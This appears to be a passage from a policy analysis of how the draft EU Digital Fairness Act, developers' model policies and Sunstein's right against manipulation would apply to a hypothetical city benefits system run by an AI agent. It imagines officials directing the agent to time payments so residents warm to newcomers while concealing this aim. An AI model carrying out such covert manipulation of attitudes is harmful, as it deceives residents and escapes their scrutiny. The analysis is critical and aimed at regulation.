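The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. The European Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had not yet taken positions. The Act would apply twelve months after entering into force.

Article 10 of the proposal would forbid traders from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The existing Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but only for online platforms. The proposal also reaches further than its title suggests, because it would replace the EU's general law on unfair commercial practices, which applies offline too (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness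 Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*).

Some provisions concern people's circumstances. The test for vulnerability would include any misfortune or situation serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, so a tenant facing eviction might qualify whatever her age or health. Consumers would also be able to turn off endless scrolling and automatic video playback, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. These features are part of a user's surroundings, but only on screen.

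But the law would govern how businesses treat consumers, and a city paying benefits isn't selling anything. If the city handed its housing to a private company, the law could cover the company's website and its dealings with tenants. Even then, it would mainly concern tenants' economic decisions. A landlord who used short leases to push tenants into buying expensive insurance would risk breaking it, but might not if the aim were to make tenants hostile to newcomers.

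### Developers' own policies

AI developers also publish rules for their models, and some of these apply outside Europe and to systems that no regulator has examined. These rules are company policies, so the companies can change them.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, describing the character and conduct it wants from them. Its discussion of honesty covers manipulation. Claude should influence people through legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. These rules are written mainly for an assistant talking to someone, but another piece of advice applies more widely. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. An agent told to set payment dates to make residents more tolerant, and to keep quiet about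 it, would therefore have reason to stop.

The constitution's guidance on power may be more useful against B than its guidance on manipulation. Under the constitution, Claude should not help people gain or use power illegitimately, and should consider whether they are acting through a fair process, remain accountable and are open about what they do. The officials in B would fail all three tests. But the constitution focuses most on extreme concentrations of power, and an agent that saw only a request to pay claims faster could not know about the memo.

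OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, tells the assistant not to steer users toward an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or emphasising some views over others. In B, however, the agenda belongs to the officials. The residents may not be users either, since a claimant whose payment date is chosen by software may never communicate with it. The 2025 versions of the Spec contain broader commitments, including one against the use of OpenAI's models for manipulation at scale or to undermine human autonomy. Whether that commitment covers B depends on whether B is manipulation, which is disputed. The Spec also asks agents that act in the world to limit harmful side effects and tell people about them. This rule comes closest to covering variant F, but an agent would first have to recognise a slow change in attitudes as a side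 effect.

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a dangerous capability. In September 2025 it added a threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework for models that could be misused to cause severe harm by systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of their interactions with the model. It tests for this by having people discuss subjects such as public policy, money or health with a model and measuring how their beliefs and choices change.

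Such tests show little about an agent that controls leases. A model could be a poor persuader and still change people's attitudes by making them insecure. Variant D hardly requires an advanced model, since a simple program can pay everyone three weeks late. D is possible because of the authority the city has given the system, so a test of the model's capabilities would have to be combined with a review of what it is allowed to control.

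### Sunstein's right against manipulation

Cass Sunstein argues for a right not to be manipulated in his 2025 book *Manipulation*. He is mainly concerned with influence that fails to respect people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. He thinks both officials and companies should respect the moral right, but he is more cautious about a legal one, because a general ban would be vague and might forbid much ordinary behaviour. He would begin with specific practices, especially those that take people's money or time without their real consent, such as hidden fees.

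This is a sensible way to start a law, but B would be among the last cases the law covered. The officials take neither money nor time from residents, and if residents just have less to fear, the officials don't clearly bypass anyone's reflection. The moral right would do more for a resident who starts giving outsiders more weight without being given a reason. She would still have to show that security had this effect on her, and no study has yet shown that for anyone.

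### What a rule for conditions could require

A rule aimed at conditions could regulate particular uses of power over people's circumstances without defining manipulation. The table lists five possible requirements. No source proposes all five.

| Requirement | Variants it would catch | What comes from sources | What this reference infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose any aim to change attitudes | B, D, and F once officials know | Publicity test; EU duties to disclose the use of AI | Extending disclosure to aims pursued through conditions |
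| No false or manufactured threat, and no false safety | C, D | EU ban on harmful deceptive techniques | The ban on manufactured threats |
| No benefits conditional on attitudes | E | EU ban on social scoring | A ban that applies without any score |
| A way to contest and reverse the influence | B, D, E | Ammann's criterion of being able to slow, stop or reverse a change | Independent inspection of the whole system |
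| Monitoring for unforeseen shifts | F | Commission's call for precautions against foreseeable harm; OpenAI's rule on side effects | Measuring attitudes in particular |

Disclosure would deal most directly with B, but officials could describe their aim as "social cohesion" or never write it down. EU law already requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system or looking at certain AI-made content, but Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) observes that those responsible for fraud are the least likely to apply a label. A duty to publish the system's instructions and what it is rewarded for would be harder to evade. If its reward included a survey of attitudes to newcomers, publication would reveal that even if officials described their aim vaguely. However, claimants could use the published details to cheat.

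A ban on manufactured threats could use what people are entitled to as its baseline, as suggested earlier, so that a payment counts as late if it misses a legal deadline. But the city could then extend the deadline from two weeks to six, and a payment that took six weeks would no longer count as late. Lawmakers could require the city to justify such a change with reasons unrelated to people's attitudes, such as cost or fraud, but the city could easily invent those reasons.

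Making benefits independent of attitudes would be simpler, since officials seldom need to know what a claimant thinks of her neighbours. But they do need to regulate what people do. They can fairly require a landlord who takes public money not to turn newcomers away, whatever he feels about them. This leaves a loophole, because officials can use conduct as a proxy for attitudes. A city that could no longer reward residents for speaking warmly about newcomers might give shorter waiting times to those who attended its welcome evenings, which would still put pressure on residents to show the approved attitude.

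Residents could contest B only with the kind of independent inspection described earlier. Reversing its effects would be harder, because a city can't restore an attitude the way it can restore a lease, and withdrawing residents' security to bring back their old opinions would be variant D. A sensible remedy for B would leave the security in place, remove the aim and transfer control of the system to people who had no part in the secret. Residents who had come to like newcomers could then decide for themselves what they think of that change.

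Monitoring is the only one of the five that could detect F before officials learned of the effect some other way, but it would require a large survey. Detecting a 1-point shift would take about 9,800 people in each group, four times as many as the trial described earlier would need for a 2-point shift. A shift too small for the survey to detect could still decide a close referendum.

To find out whether its system was changing attitudes, the city would have to survey residents about newcomers, and officials could use the answers to run B or E. A separate body could instead survey an anonymous sample and publish only the averages, never giving the benefits system the answers, so that officials would learn that attitudes had changed without learning which residents had changed theirs.
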